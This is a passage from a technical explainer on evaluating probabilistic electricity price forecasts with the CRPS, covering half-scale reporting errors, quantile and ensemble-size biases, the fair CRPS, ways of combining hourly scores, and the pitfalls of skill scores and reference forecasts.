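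The criticism is partly correct. The CRPS penalizes moderate miscalibration only lightly, and it penalizes a forecast that is too narrow less than one that is too wide by the same factor. If the true distribution is normal and the forecast is 20% too narrow, its 90% interval contains only 81% of outcomes, but the expected CRPS rises by just 1.1%. With half the true spread, the interval contains 59% of outcomes and the expected CRPS rises by 8.1%. A model with better information could easily offset an increase of that size and still score lower. Someone who sets aside money or reserves according to its 90% interval would then find that outcomes fall outside it almost twice as often as stated, or about four times as often with half the spread.

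This is a reason to check calibration separately. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) treats scores as measures of overall skill and calibration checks as a complement that reveals errors in the probabilities more directly. The usual check is to compute $F(y)$, which gives each outcome's position in its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecasts are too narrow, the values pile up at both ends. Lettner and colleagues ran this check on their own models and found clear signs of bias or overconfidence that the CRPS alone would not have revealed.

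## Point forecasts, absolute error and the scale of the score

Many electricity price models produce only a point forecast, and researchers often want to compare them with models that produce distributions. The CRPS allows this, because a point forecast can be treated as a distribution with all its probability on one value. Its CRPS is then the absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

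### From the integral to the absolute error

Suppose a forecaster puts all the probability on a price $m$, and the actual price $y$ is higher. The forecast CDF jumps from 0 to 1 at $m$, and the step function for the outcome does so at $y$.

| Prices | $F(x)$ | Step | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $m$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From $m$ up to $y$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| From $y$ upwards | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the stretch between $m$ and $y$ contributes to the integral. It has height 1 and length $y-m$, so

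$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\int_m^y 1\,dx = y-m.$$

If the price $y$ is lower than the forecast $m$, the gap is −1 instead of 1 everywhere between $y$ and $m$. Its square is still 1, so the area is $m-y$. Either way, the score is $|y-m|$. For example, a point forecast of 85 euros scores 45 when the price is 130.

For a point forecast, an error of 40 euros gives a score only twice as large as an error of 20 euros, even though the formula contains a square. The square applies to the gap in probability, which is always 0 or 1 here, so squaring doesn't change it.

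The distance form gives the same result, because its first term is $|m-y|$ and its second term is zero.

Software needs no special case for point forecasts either. Jordan and colleagues compute the score of an ensemble from its sorted members $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(M)}$:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_{(i)}-y)\Bigl(M\,\mathbf{1}\{y<x_{(i)}\}-i+\tfrac12\Bigr).$$

If every member equals $m$ and the outcome is higher, each term is $(y-m)(i-\tfrac12)$. The terms add up to $(y-m)M^2/2$, and the score is again $y-m$.

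### Units and the best single number

The CRPS integrates the squared gap, which has no unit, over prices in euros per megawatt-hour, so the score is in euros per megawatt-hour. Converting the prices and forecasts into another currency multiplies the score by the exchange rate. Adding 10 euros to all of them leaves the score unchanged.

A score in euros is easy to read, but it rises and falls with the volatility of the market. The Johnson's SU networks of Marcjasz and colleagues had a CRPS of 2.60 on German prices up to the end of 2020, after doubling the published figure, which is on half the scale. Lipiecki and Weron trained nearly the same kind of network for 2021–2025 and got 10.70. The absolute error of the median rose from 3.56 to 14.58. Both scores rose about fourfold, mainly because prices varied much more in the later years. Scores from different years or markets are therefore a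 poor guide to which model is better.

If a forecaster can report only one number, the median gives the best expected score. Raising the number by one euro brings it a euro closer to the outcomes above it and takes it a euro further from those below. This reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above the number, so the expected error is smallest at the median. In the five-member forecast for hour 19, the median of 85 euros has an expected absolute error of 21 euros, while the average of 92 euros has one of 22.4 euros.

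Under squared error, the mean of a forecast distribution is a better point forecast than the median. Marcjasz and colleagues therefore use the median of each distribution to compute the absolute error and the mean to compute the squared error. Lipiecki and Weron use the median for both.

The difference matters when a quantity has a long upper tail, which pulls the average above the median. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) compares 24 forecasting set-ups on data from 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq, where daily consumption is strongly skewed. In an early run, 57% of outcomes fell below the "median" produced by tree-based models trained on squared error. When Neupane trained the models on absolute error instead, the share was 51%.

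### What a forecaster gains by stating the uncertainty

Because the CRPS is proper, a forecaster who knows the true distribution cannot expect a better score by reporting only its median. For a normal distribution, we can calculate how much worse the median's expected score is.

If the outcome is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average distance from the median is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}=0.798\sigma$. The expected CRPS of the correct distribution is $\sigma/\sqrt\pi=0.564\sigma$, which is $1/\sqrt2=0.707$ times as large.

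A correct normal forecast therefore scores 29% lower than its own median, although both use the same information about tomorrow's price. The difference depends somewhat on the shape of the distribution. It is 33% if every value in a range is equally likely, and 25% for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal.

Point and distributional forecasts can both be scored with the CRPS, but a gap of about 25% between their scores may reflect no difference in information about the price. For example, Marcjasz and colleagues' point-forecast networks had an average absolute error of 3.61 euros, which is also their CRPS. The normal networks with averaged quantiles had a CRPS of 2.70 euros, which is 25% lower. The entire gain came from stating the uncertainty, because the medians of the normal networks missed by 3.67 euros on average, slightly more than the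 point forecasts.

That gain is real for someone who needs to know the risk of a high price. But a researcher who wants to know which model's central forecast is closer to the price should compare the absolute errors of the medians. To compare distributions, the researcher should first turn the point forecast into a distribution, for instance by adding the model's past errors to it. A skill score (one minus the ratio of a model's score to that of a reference) has the same problem when the reference is a point forecast, because a normal forecast with the same centre and the right spread already gets a skill score of 29%.

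The distribution scores better than the point forecast on average, but not every evening. Suppose the correct forecast is a normal distribution centred on 85 euros with a standard deviation of 20, and the point forecast is 85. If the price is exactly 85, the distribution scores 4.7 and the point forecast scores 0. The point forecast does better whenever the price falls within about 5 euros of 85, which happens on roughly one evening in five. For prices far from the centre, the distribution's score is lower by about $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, or 11 euros.

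A normal forecast that is much too wide can lose to its own median on average as well. Suppose its centre is right and its standard deviation is $k$ times the true one. Dividing its expected CRPS by the median's expected absolute error gives

$$\sqrt{1+k^2}-\frac{k}{\sqrt2}.$$

The two forecasts tie when this equals 1, that is, when $\sqrt{1+k^2}=1+k/\sqrt2$. Squaring both sides gives $1+k^2=1+\sqrt2\,k+k^2/2$, which simplifies to $k^2=2\sqrt2\,k$. The solutions are $k=0$, the point forecast itself, and $k=2\sqrt2\approx2.83$.

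| Stated spread ÷ true spread | CRPS ÷ absolute error of the median |
|---|---|
| 0 (point forecast) | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.934 |
| 0.5 | 0.764 |
| 1 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.822 |
| 2.83 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.295 |

Any forecast with too little spread still scores better than one with none. At the upper limit, the forecast is so wide that its 50% interval would contain 94% of the outcomes. If the centre is also wrong by one true standard deviation, the limit rises to about 4.2, because the extra width helps to cover the bias.

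Neupane's simplest baseline repeats the last day's consumption and widens its distribution with the square root of the number of days ahead. Over the first week the distribution was too wide, and its 80% intervals contained 96% of the outcomes. As a result, its CRPS was only 5% below the absolute error of its median, compared with 22% for the best model.

### The half-scale CRPS

Researchers often approximate the CRPS by computing the pinball loss at 99 percentiles, averaging the results and multiplying by 2. Some leave out the multiplication and call the average the CRPS.

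Lipiecki and Weron point out that three studies of electricity prices do this, including the one by Marcjasz and colleagues. Weron is a co-author of all three and Lipiecki of one, so they are correcting their own earlier work. The same slip appears in the documentation of the scoringrules software, where *Ensemble forecasts* presents three forms of the CRPS as equal although the quantile form lacks the factor of 2. The page's formulas for ensembles include it.

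Dividing the reported score by the absolute error of the median shows which scale a table uses. For the Johnson's SU networks, Marcjasz and colleagues report 1.299 and 3.564, a ratio of 0.36. For TabPFN-3 in Germany, Lipiecki and Weron report 9.15 and 12.59, a ratio of 0.73. Doubling the Johnson's SU score also gives a ratio of 0.73. The ratios for all eleven models in Lipiecki and Weron's three markets are between 0.72 and 0.77, while those for the nine distributional forecasts in Marcjasz and colleagues' study are between 0.36 and 0.39.

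When a forecast matches the true distribution, its expected CRPS is half the average distance between two independent draws. That distance is at least the expected absolute error of the median, because the median is the fixed value with the smallest average distance to a draw. The expected CRPS is therefore at least half the expected absolute error, and because the score is proper, it is at most the full error. The ratio of the two lies between 0.5 and 1, or between 0.25 and 0.5 on the half scale. A badly miscalibrated forecast can fall outside these limits, but ratios near 0.37 for every model in a table are a clear sign of the half scale.

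Within one table, the missing factor does not change the ranking, the percentage differences or the results of significance tests. It causes problems when someone combines scores from different sources, because if two models are equally good, the one scored on the half scale looks twice as good.

Suppose a researcher compares the published score of the Johnson's SU networks, which is 1.299 on the half scale, with a linear-regression benchmark recomputed on the full scale, which is 3.15. The networks seem to have cut the score by 59%, although the true reduction is 18%. If the scales are swapped, the networks score 2.60 and the benchmark 1.575, so the benchmark seems to be 39% better.

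Mixing half-scale scores with absolute errors is just as misleading. In that study, the naive forecast has a half-scale CRPS of 3.585 and the point-forecast networks have an absolute error of 3.610. A mixed table would rank the naive forecast just ahead of the networks, even though its full-scale CRPS is 7.17.

Reporting the half-scale figure is acceptable if its name is clear. Lipiecki and Weron mention that PriceFM, a model trained on prices from 38 European market zones, was evaluated with a measure its developers call the average quantile loss.

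### Too few quantiles

Even with the factor of 2, the result depends on the quantile levels. Neupane's models return nine quantiles, from 10% to 90% in steps of 10, and Neupane computes the CRPS as twice the average of their pinball losses. According to Neupane, this leaves out the outer tails and slightly understates the CRPS, equally for every model.

Averaging the pinball loss over the nine levels from 10% to 90% overstates the CRPS of a correct normal forecast, because it leaves out the smallest losses. The expected pinball loss of such a forecast at each quantile is $\sigma$ times the standard normal density there. This is $0.399\sigma$ at the median and $0.175\sigma$ at the 10% and 90% levels, and it falls towards zero further out. The average gives a CRPS of $0.617\sigma$ instead of $0.564\sigma$, an excess of 9%. Dividing the sum of the losses by ten, the number of steps between 0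 and 100%, gives $0.556\sigma$, which is 1.5% too low. Neupane's description fits this second version.

The error also differs between models. The nine levels average 50%, so a point forecast's score is exactly its absolute error. A normal forecast's score is 7.7% too high if its spread is half the true spread, and 8.6% too high if its spread is twice the true spread.

These differences can reverse the order of two close models. Suppose model A's errors have a standard deviation of 10 euros, and its forecast distributions have the same standard deviation. Model B uses better information, and its errors have a standard deviation of 9.3 euros, but the standard deviation of its forecast distributions is only half that.

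| | Exact expected CRPS | From nine quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, correct spread | 5.64 | 6.17 |
| Model B, half the correct spread | 5.67 | 6.11 |

Model A is slightly better, but scoring with nine quantiles ranks the overconfident model B ahead of it. Such reversals happen only when the forecasts differ clearly in calibration or in the shape of their distributions. Among normal forecasts with almost the right spread, the percentage error is nearly the same, so it rarely changes their order.

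The grid also leaves out the shape of the forecast beyond its outermost levels. Two forecasts with the same nine quantiles get the same score, even if one gives far more probability to a price spike within its top 10%.

Finer grids reduce these errors. With 99 percentiles, the average is about 1% too high for a correct normal forecast. Choosing better levels helps even more. Jordan and colleagues' formula is equivalent to twice the average pinball loss at the levels $(i-\tfrac12)/M$. For nine quantiles, these levels run from 5.6% to 94.4% in steps of 11.1 points, and they cut the error for a correct normal forecast from 9% to less than 1%.

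### Too few ensemble members

Ensembles lead to a similar problem. If a forecasting system draws $M$ members at random from its predictive distribution, the ensemble scores worse on average than the distribution itself. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, derived the difference:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{CRPS}_M]=\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{CRPS}_\infty]+\frac{\mathbb{E}|X-X'|}{2M}.$$

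The cause is the self-pairs in the distance form. They make the estimated average distance too small by a fraction $1/M$, so the formula subtracts too little.

The expected CRPS of the true distribution is half the average distance between two random draws from it. An ensemble of $M$ members drawn from that distribution scores higher on average by a fraction $1/M$, which is 10% for ten members and 2% for fifty. A single random draw therefore has twice the expected score of the full distribution, and is a worse point forecast than the median.

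This can make a worse system look better. Suppose two calibrated systems have true scores of 5.00 and 5.30 euros. If the better one has ten members and the other has fifty, their average scores will be about 5.50 and 5.41. Ferro and colleagues warn that one system may appear superior only because its ensemble is larger. They also show how to estimate the score an ensemble of a different size would get. For members and outcomes that come from the same distribution, the expected score of an $M$-member ensemble is that of an $m$-member ensemble times

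$$\frac{m(M+1)}{M(m+1)}.$$

Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, showed that the usual CRPS favours distributions that are too narrow when the ensemble members are drawn from them at random. For a normal outcome, Ferro calculated the spread of the members' distribution that gives the best expected score with two, four and eight members. The same formula gives the other rows.

| Members | Excess score with the correct spread | Best spread ÷ true spread |
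|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.63 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.83 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.96 |

With one member, the expected score is best when the ensemble has no spread and the member is always the median. The incentive to reduce the spread shrinks as members are added, but a developer who tunes a ten-member ensemble with the usual CRPS will still make it about 17% too narrow.

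The remedy is the unbiased version without the self-pairs, known as the fair CRPS:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}^{\text{fair}}=\frac1M\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|.$$

The expected value of the fair CRPS equals the CRPS of the underlying distribution for any number of members, as long as the members are independent draws. For four members and a true standard deviation of 1, the usual CRPS has an expected value of 0.705 for the correct spread and 0.676 for a spread of 0.63. The fair CRPS gives 0.564 and 0.588, so the correct spread gets the lower, better score.

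The correction does not always change a ranking. Ferro compared seasonal rainfall forecasts from ECMWF and Météo-France. The usual scores were 51 and 42 millimetres per month and the fair scores were 49 and 39, so Météo-France scored better on both. The correction changed each score by only 2 or 3 millimetres per month, much less than the scores' standard errors of 8.8 and 6.5.

Weather researchers now use the fair version routinely. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate AI weather models with 56-member ensembles, although 50 members is more common. With the usual CRPS, the six extra members would lower the score of a perfect ensemble by only 0.2%. The paper's formula for the fair score has no factor of ½ before the sum over pairs, which is correct only if the sum counts each pair once. If a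 program uses this formula but counts every pair in both orders, the expected score of a perfect ensemble is zero.

With two members, the fair CRPS is zero whenever the outcome falls between them, whether they are 84 and 86 euros or 0 and 1,000, so it is informative only when averaged over many cases. Kossaifi and colleagues cite earlier work that found a related problem when training models on the fair score. If most members match the outcome exactly, the score barely constrains the remaining ones. The models in that work were trained on a mixture of the usual and fair versions.

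The right version depends on what the evaluator wants to judge. The scoringrules package uses the usual CRPS by default, on the grounds that people generally have to base decisions on the members they have. For someone who receives only ten members and treats them as the whole forecast, the extra 10% is a real loss. A developer who wants to know which of two models is better, regardless of the number of members, should use the fair version.

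The fair version is wrong for members that are not random draws. Ferro cites a result by Jochen Bröcker that the usual CRPS is the right score when the members are quantiles at the levels $(i-\tfrac12)/M$. Applying the fair formula to nine such quantiles of a correct normal forecast gives an expected score that is 11% too low.

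## Adding hourly scores into one number

A model that forecasts all 24 prices of a day gets 24 CRPS values, but someone choosing between two models usually wants one figure for each. The simplest is the summed score, which for day $d$ is

$$S_d=\sum_{h=1}^{24}\mathrm{CRPS}(F_{d,h},\,p_{d,h}),$$

where $F_{d,h}$ is the predictive distribution for hour $h$ and $p_{d,h}$ is the price. Dividing by 24 gives the average hourly score, which most tables report as a model's CRPS. The two figures rank models the same way when every day has all its hours. Clock changes hardly matter. An average of daily averages gives each hour of the 23-hour spring day about 4% more weight than an ordinary hour.

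Missing forecasts are a bigger problem. Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to the same situations. A model with no forecasts for some evening hours would get a misleadingly good average, because those hours are the hardest to forecast. Evaluators should therefore compare models only on hours that all of them covered. Neupane checked this before scoring the household demand forecasts, and each of the 24 set-ups has forecasts for the same 54,720 cases.

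### Why volatile hours dominate

The difference between two models' summed scores is the sum of their 24 loss differentials, each of which is one model's score minus the other's in the same hour. An hour affects the comparison only through its differential. If both models score 30 euros at 19:00, that hour has no effect on which model has the lower total, however volatile it is.

Differentials tend to be larger in volatile hours, because the CRPS grows in proportion to the scale of prices. Suppose prices are normally distributed around their forecast centre, with a standard deviation of 5 euros at night and 30 euros in the evening. A correct forecast then scores 2.8 at night and 16.9 in the evening. A score that is 5% worse is 0.14 euros higher in a night hour and 0.85 euros higher in an evening hour. In the sum, being 5% better in one evening hour therefore offsets being 5% worse in six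 night hours.

For example, over a long test period, model A might be slightly better in the 20 calm hours of the day and model B clearly better in the four peak hours.

| Average CRPS (€/MWh) | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each calm hour | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Each peak hour | 8.0 | 6.2 | +1.8 |
| All 20 calm hours | 20.0 | 26.0 | −6.0 |
| All 4 peak hours | 32.0 | 24.8 | +7.2 |
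| Whole day | 52.0 | 50.8 | +1.2 |

Model B's summed score is 2.3% lower than A's, although A is better in 20 of the 24 hours. The four peak hours are only a sixth of the day but contribute 62% of A's total. The result is also fragile, because the two models would tie if B scored 6.5 in the peak hours instead of 6.2.

Unusual days can dominate in the same way. If B's score is 50 euros lower than A's in a single hour with a price spike, that cancels the lead A built up over the calm hours of more than eight days.

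### What the sum rewards

Gneiting and Raftery note that a finite sum of strictly proper scoring rules is strictly proper. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the prices of different hours are correlated. Reporting the true distribution for an hour minimizes the expected score for that hour and does not affect the scores of the other hours. A forecaster therefore cannot lower the expected total score by misreporting the calm hours to do better in the peak hours, or the other way round.

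The argument also works if the evaluator multiplies each hour's score by a positive weight, as long as the weights do not depend on the outcomes. For example, a company that buys ten times as much electricity at 19:00 as at 03:00 could give the 19:00 score ten times the weight.

The summed score is proper for the 24 hourly distributions, but it doesn't measure how well a forecast captures the dependence between hours. Two forecasts can have the same 24 distributions even if a high price at 18:00 makes a high price at 19:00 more likely in one and the hours are independent in the other. Their summed scores are identical every day, although they imply different distributions for the day's total.

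With equal weights, the summed score shows which model has the lower expected total penalty, counting a euro of CRPS the same at 03:00 as at 19:00. This suits someone who trades the same volume every hour, but is less suitable for someone who wants a model that is good at all times of day, because a model can have the lower total thanks to just four hours.

### Other ways to combine the hours

Some evaluators use relative scores to stop volatile hours from dominating the total. They usually compute each model's skill score against a reference forecast, such as the distribution of past prices. Suppose the reference scores 2 in each calm hour and 10 in each peak hour, or 80 for the day. Model A's skill is then 1 − 1/2 = 0.50 in a calm hour and 1 − 8/10 = 0.20 in a peak hour. Model B's skill is 0.35 in a calm hour and 0.38 in a peak hour.

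| Rule | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed score | 52.0 | 50.8 | B |
| Skill of the summed scores | 0.350 | 0.365 | B |
| Mean of the 24 hourly skill scores | 0.450 | 0.355 | A |
| Geometric mean of the ratios to the reference | 0.541 | 0.645 | A |
| Hours won | 20 | 4 | A |

Ranking models by the skill of their summed scores always gives the same order as ranking them by the sums, because the evaluator divides both models' sums by the reference's sum of 80 euros. Only the units change, from euros to a share of the reference's score.

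The mean of the hourly skill scores is different because each hour has its own denominator. If $S_h$ is the model's average score in hour $h$ and $R_h$ is the reference's, the mean is

$$\frac{1}{24}\sum_{h=1}^{24}\left(1-\frac{S_h}{R_h}\right)=1-\frac{1}{24}\sum_{h=1}^{24}\frac{S_h}{R_h}.$$

This is a weighted sum in which each hour has the weight $1/R_h$. A euro of CRPS counts five times as much in a calm hour as in a peak hour, so A's lead in the calm hours adds 20 × 0.3/2 = 3.0, while B's lead in the peak hours adds only 4 × 1.8/10 = 0.72. This rule makes sense if a score 10% lower than the reference's is equally valuable at any time of day.

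The geometric mean multiplies the 24 ratios $S_h/R_h$ and takes the 24th root. Halving the score in any one hour lowers this mean by the same percentage, whatever that score was. The reference cancels out when two models are compared, so it can't change their order. Model A's geometric mean is 16% lower than B's with any reference. Neupane uses a geometric mean for the point forecasts of the 38 homes so that a few difficult homes do not dominate the result.

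When evaluators count hours won, a win by one cent counts as much as a win by 100 euros. With more than two models, they often rank the models in each hour and add up the ranks. The result then depends on which other models are included. With only A and B, the rank sums are 28 and 44, and A wins. Adding five models that are worse than both in the calm hours and fall between B and A in the peak hours moves A from second to seventh place in the peak hours. The rank sums become 48 for A and 44 for B, so B wins, although neither model's forecasts have changed.

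With enough data, the true distribution has the lowest average score in every hour, so it comes first under all five rules. The rules differ only in how they rank imperfect models.

### When the reference score is close to zero

Hourly skill scores become unstable when the reference does very well in some hour. Suppose that in one of the calm hours the reference scores 0.02, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.10. Skill in that hour is then −9 for A and −4 for B, and mean skill over the day falls to 0.054 for A and 0.174 for B. The 10-cent difference in that one hour outweighs the other 23 hours and puts B ahead, although it would hardly change the summed scores.

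Very small reference scores are rare in averages over a year of hourly prices but common on individual days. For example, a reference that repeats yesterday's price will sometimes be almost exactly right. Evaluators should therefore average the forecast's and the reference's scores for each hour over all days before dividing one by the other, instead of averaging the ratios of individual days.

The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because it becomes zero when the model itself scores zero. Suppose the price is exactly zero on 5% of days, and a forecaster puts all the probability on zero every day. The forecaster scores zero the first time the price is zero, and its geometric mean over individual days stays zero from then on, so no rival can beat it. Averaging over days first also removes this problem, unless a model forecasts some hour perfectly every day.

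### How relative scores can reward misreporting

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. For example, suppose the reference always states a 30% chance of rain, so its squared penalty is 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes and states a 50% chance has a penalty of 0.25 either way. Their skill score is 0.49 if it rains and −1.78 if it stays dry, so they expect an average of −0.64. If they state 16% instead, they expect an average of +0.14. Dividing by the reference's penalty makes an error on a dry day count more than five times as much as the same error on a wet day, so the forecaster can expect a better score by stating a lower chance of rain than they believe.

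The incentive to misreport shrinks when the evaluator first averages both penalties over many cases, because the reference's average then hardly depends on any single outcome. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the squared penalty, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Gneiting and Raftery think similar arguments may apply to other proper scores. A skill score for hour 19 based on a year of data therefore gives much less incentive to misreport than one based on a single evening.

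Small samples also bias skill scores. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considers two equally good point forecasts with normally distributed errors and uses one as the reference. The skill score based on squared errors should be zero, but with $N$ cases its expected value is $1-N/(N-2)$, which is −0.25 for 10 cases and −0.006 for 365. Wheatcroft recommends reporting the difference between the two average scores instead, because that difference doesn't have this bias.

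Wheatcroft also objects that a skill of 1 would require knowing the outcome exactly. Suppose the peak-hour prices in the example are so uncertain that even the true distribution has an expected score of 6. With a reference score of 10, the highest expected skill is then 0.40. Model B's 0.38 would be close to the best possible, though it looks mediocre on a scale that ends at 1.

Ranking forecasters can also reward misreporting. Suppose two forecasters compete on a single day, and the one with the lower squared penalty wins. One has stated a 75% chance of rain, and the other believes the chance is 70%. By the second forecaster's own estimate, reporting 70% has a 30% chance of winning, because it wins only if the day is dry, while reporting 80% has a 70% chance, because it wins if it rains. The honest report is less likely to win even though it has the lower expected penalty. Over many days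 the better forecaster usually wins anyway, but a short contest gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate.

### One contest ranked in three ways

In practice, the choice of rule may matter little when the models differ a lot. In *Learning to forecast*, Bracher, Koster and colleagues (2023) describe a university course in Karlsruhe in which students submitted weekly forecasts of the return of the German stock index DAX, the temperature and the wind speed for 14 weeks, each at five horizons. Each forecast had five quantiles, and the organisers scored them with twice the average pinball loss, which approximates the CRPS.

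The organisers ranked the entrants in each of the 15 combinations of quantity and horizon and averaged the ranks. They did not average the scores themselves because the errors are in degrees for temperature, kilometres per hour for wind and percent for stock returns, and because scores tend to be larger at longer horizons. An entrant who submitted no forecast for a target received 1.01 times the worst average score of any participant.

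They later re-ranked the 21 entrants by summed skill scores and by summed raw scores. The correlation between any two of the three rankings was at least 98.4%, but the entrant who came second by ranks and by skill scores came first by raw scores.

The top two entrants were close. Bracher and colleagues drew 10,000 alternative seasons by resampling the weeks and ranked the entrants by the original method in each. The actual winner came first in 48.5% of them and the runner-up in 31.8%, so the change of rule swapped two entrants whose order was already uncertain. By contrast, the rules rank models A and B differently because each model is better at different times of day, and more data would not remove this difference.

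Bracher and colleagues consider the sum of raw scores theoretically more attractive than the other two rules because its propriety is clearer. Their main objection is that it mixes units, but that does not apply to 24 hourly prices that are all in euros per megawatt-hour.

Evaluators can use relative weights and keep the score proper if they fix the weights before the test period. Neupane did this for the CRPS, dividing each home's score by the average absolute change in its consumption from one week to the next, measured on earlier data. For electricity prices, the divisor could be the average absolute change in the same hour's price from one week to the next. If this average were 2 for the calm hours and 10 for the peak hours, the scaled sums would be 13.2 for model A and 15.5 for model B, so A would score better.

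The drawback of scaling by past errors is that the scale may be out of date. Neupane's test year was calmer than the years before it, so even a forecast that repeated last week's values scored below 1 when scaled by its own past errors.

In Neupane's results, the top-ranked forecaster still depended on whether scaled scores or ranks were averaged. For forecasts up to a week ahead, Amazon's Chronos-2 had the lowest average scaled CRPS, 0.528, and a mean rank of 3.74. A combination of seven models had the best mean rank, 3.55, and a slightly higher average scaled CRPS, 0.531.

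### The choice of reference

A skill score depends heavily on the reference forecast. In the German price study by Marcjasz and colleagues, the Johnson's SU networks have a skill of 0.64 against the naive forecast but only 0.18 against linear regression with quantile regression. In *Assessing the Performance–Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, Lettner, El Ashhab and colleagues (2026) list weak baselines among the field's recurring faults and acknowledge that their own study uses four simple statistical baselines instead of the established benchmark models.

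Gneiting and Raftery describe climatology, the usual reference in weather forecasting, as an estimate of the quantity's long-run distribution. For the maximum temperature in Seattle on 4 July, it might be a smoothed record of past temperatures on that date. Electricity forecasters can do something similar with prices from the same hour on earlier days. For hour 19 next Tuesday, they might use the hour-19 prices from the last few weeks' working days as an ensemble. This reference reflects the daily pattern and the usual spread for that hour, but no specific information about next Tuesday, such as the wind forecast.

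An alternative reference is a single distribution of prices from all hours. It is much weaker, and using it can change the ranking under the mean of hourly skill scores. Suppose it is so wide that it scores 9 in the calm hours and 10 in the peak hours. The weights $1/R_h$ are then nearly equal, and the mean hourly skill is 0.774 for model A and 0.776 for model B. With the earlier reference, the same forecasts gave 0.450 for A and 0.355 for B.

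### False skill from a pooled reference

A reference that ignores known differences between hours also makes every model look more skilful than it is. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrate this with two imaginary islands. The daily maximum temperature on each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is $+\alpha$ on one island and $-\alpha$ on the other. The forecast for each island is an ensemble drawn at random from that island's own climate, so it contains no information about any particular day, and its skill for the event "temperature above zero" should be zero.

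When the evaluator pools the two islands, however, the event happens on half of all days, and the reference becomes a constant forecast of 50%, which has an average squared penalty of 0.25. With $\alpha=1$, the true probabilities are 84% and 16%, and a forecaster who states them has an average penalty of 0.13. The skill, which comes entirely from knowing which island is warmer, is then about 0.47, and it rises to 0.91 with $\alpha=2$.

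Hamill and Juras examined the squared penalty and two other measures of yes-or-no forecasts, but they expect the same problem when evaluators pool different times of day. It also occurs with the CRPS, which they did not examine. Suppose night prices are normally distributed around 50 euros and evening prices around 110 euros, both with a standard deviation of 10. A forecast of each hour's usual distribution scores 5.6. A reference that mixes the two distributions scores 17.8, so the hourly forecast gets a skill of 0.68 without any information about tomorrow. A better model that scores 20% lower than the hourly forecast raises the skill only to 0.75, which makes a substantial improvement look small.

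Pooling can also change results on real data. Hamill and Juras evaluated forecasts of more than 5 millimetres of rain in a day across the United States over 25 winters. They used a threat score, which measures how often forecast and event coincide after allowing for lucky hits. The score was about 0.42 when they pooled all locations, but about 0.28 when they grouped locations with similar rain frequencies and averaged the groups' scores.

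In another island example, only the second island's forecasts are skilful. When the two islands' temperatures vary equally, their threat scores are 0.00 and 0.42, and the pooled score is 0.19. When the second island's temperatures vary three times as much, its own score is 0.53 and the pooled score is 0.50. The more variable island has nearly all the weight, much as the peak hours do in a summed score. Using a separate reference for each island doesn't correct this unequal weighting if the evaluator still divides the pooled scores, so Hamill and Juras suggest averaging the islands' skill scores.

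The mean of hourly skill scores is unstable when the reference scores close to zero. Hamill and Juras warn that such averages can also be sensitive to outliers when each group has few cases. For hourly prices, a reasonable compromise is to build the reference separately for each hour, average over at least a year, and report the summed score alongside the mean hourly skill. Hamill and Juras also recommend checking that the reference gets a skill of zero when it is scored as if it were a model.

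### Which cases an evaluator may select

An evaluator who suspects that a summed score hides differences between hours can score each hour separately. The comparison remains valid because the forecaster knows the hour when making the forecast. More generally, Waghmare and Ziegel show that the expected value of a strictly proper score is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution given the information available beforehand. This also holds within each group of cases formed from that information, so evaluators can split by weekday, season or the wind forecast published before the auction.

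Selecting cases by their outcomes, however, can reward misreporting. Suppose an evaluator wants to know which model is best at forecasting price spikes, and scores only the evenings when the price exceeded 120 euros. If the true distribution on a given evening is normal with a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 20, a spike has a 4% chance. But a forecaster who knows that only spikes count does best by reporting every evening that the price will certainly be above 120 euros, because the other evenings are not scored.

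In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) describe the choice facing a skilled forecaster whose audience looks only at extreme events. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a well-informed forecaster can predict, with a variance of 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with a variance of 2/3. The perfect forecast uses the predictable part correctly. The unconditional forecast always gives the long-run distribution of outcomes. The extremist forecast is the perfect forecast shifted up by 2.5, or 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

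| Forecast | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecast is by far the worst over all cases but the best among the highest 5% of outcomes. Extreme outcomes happen mostly when the unpredictable part is large, so even the perfect forecast is usually too low then. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast is centred on 0.67 on average, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist forecast is centred on 3.17, which is 1.17 too high.

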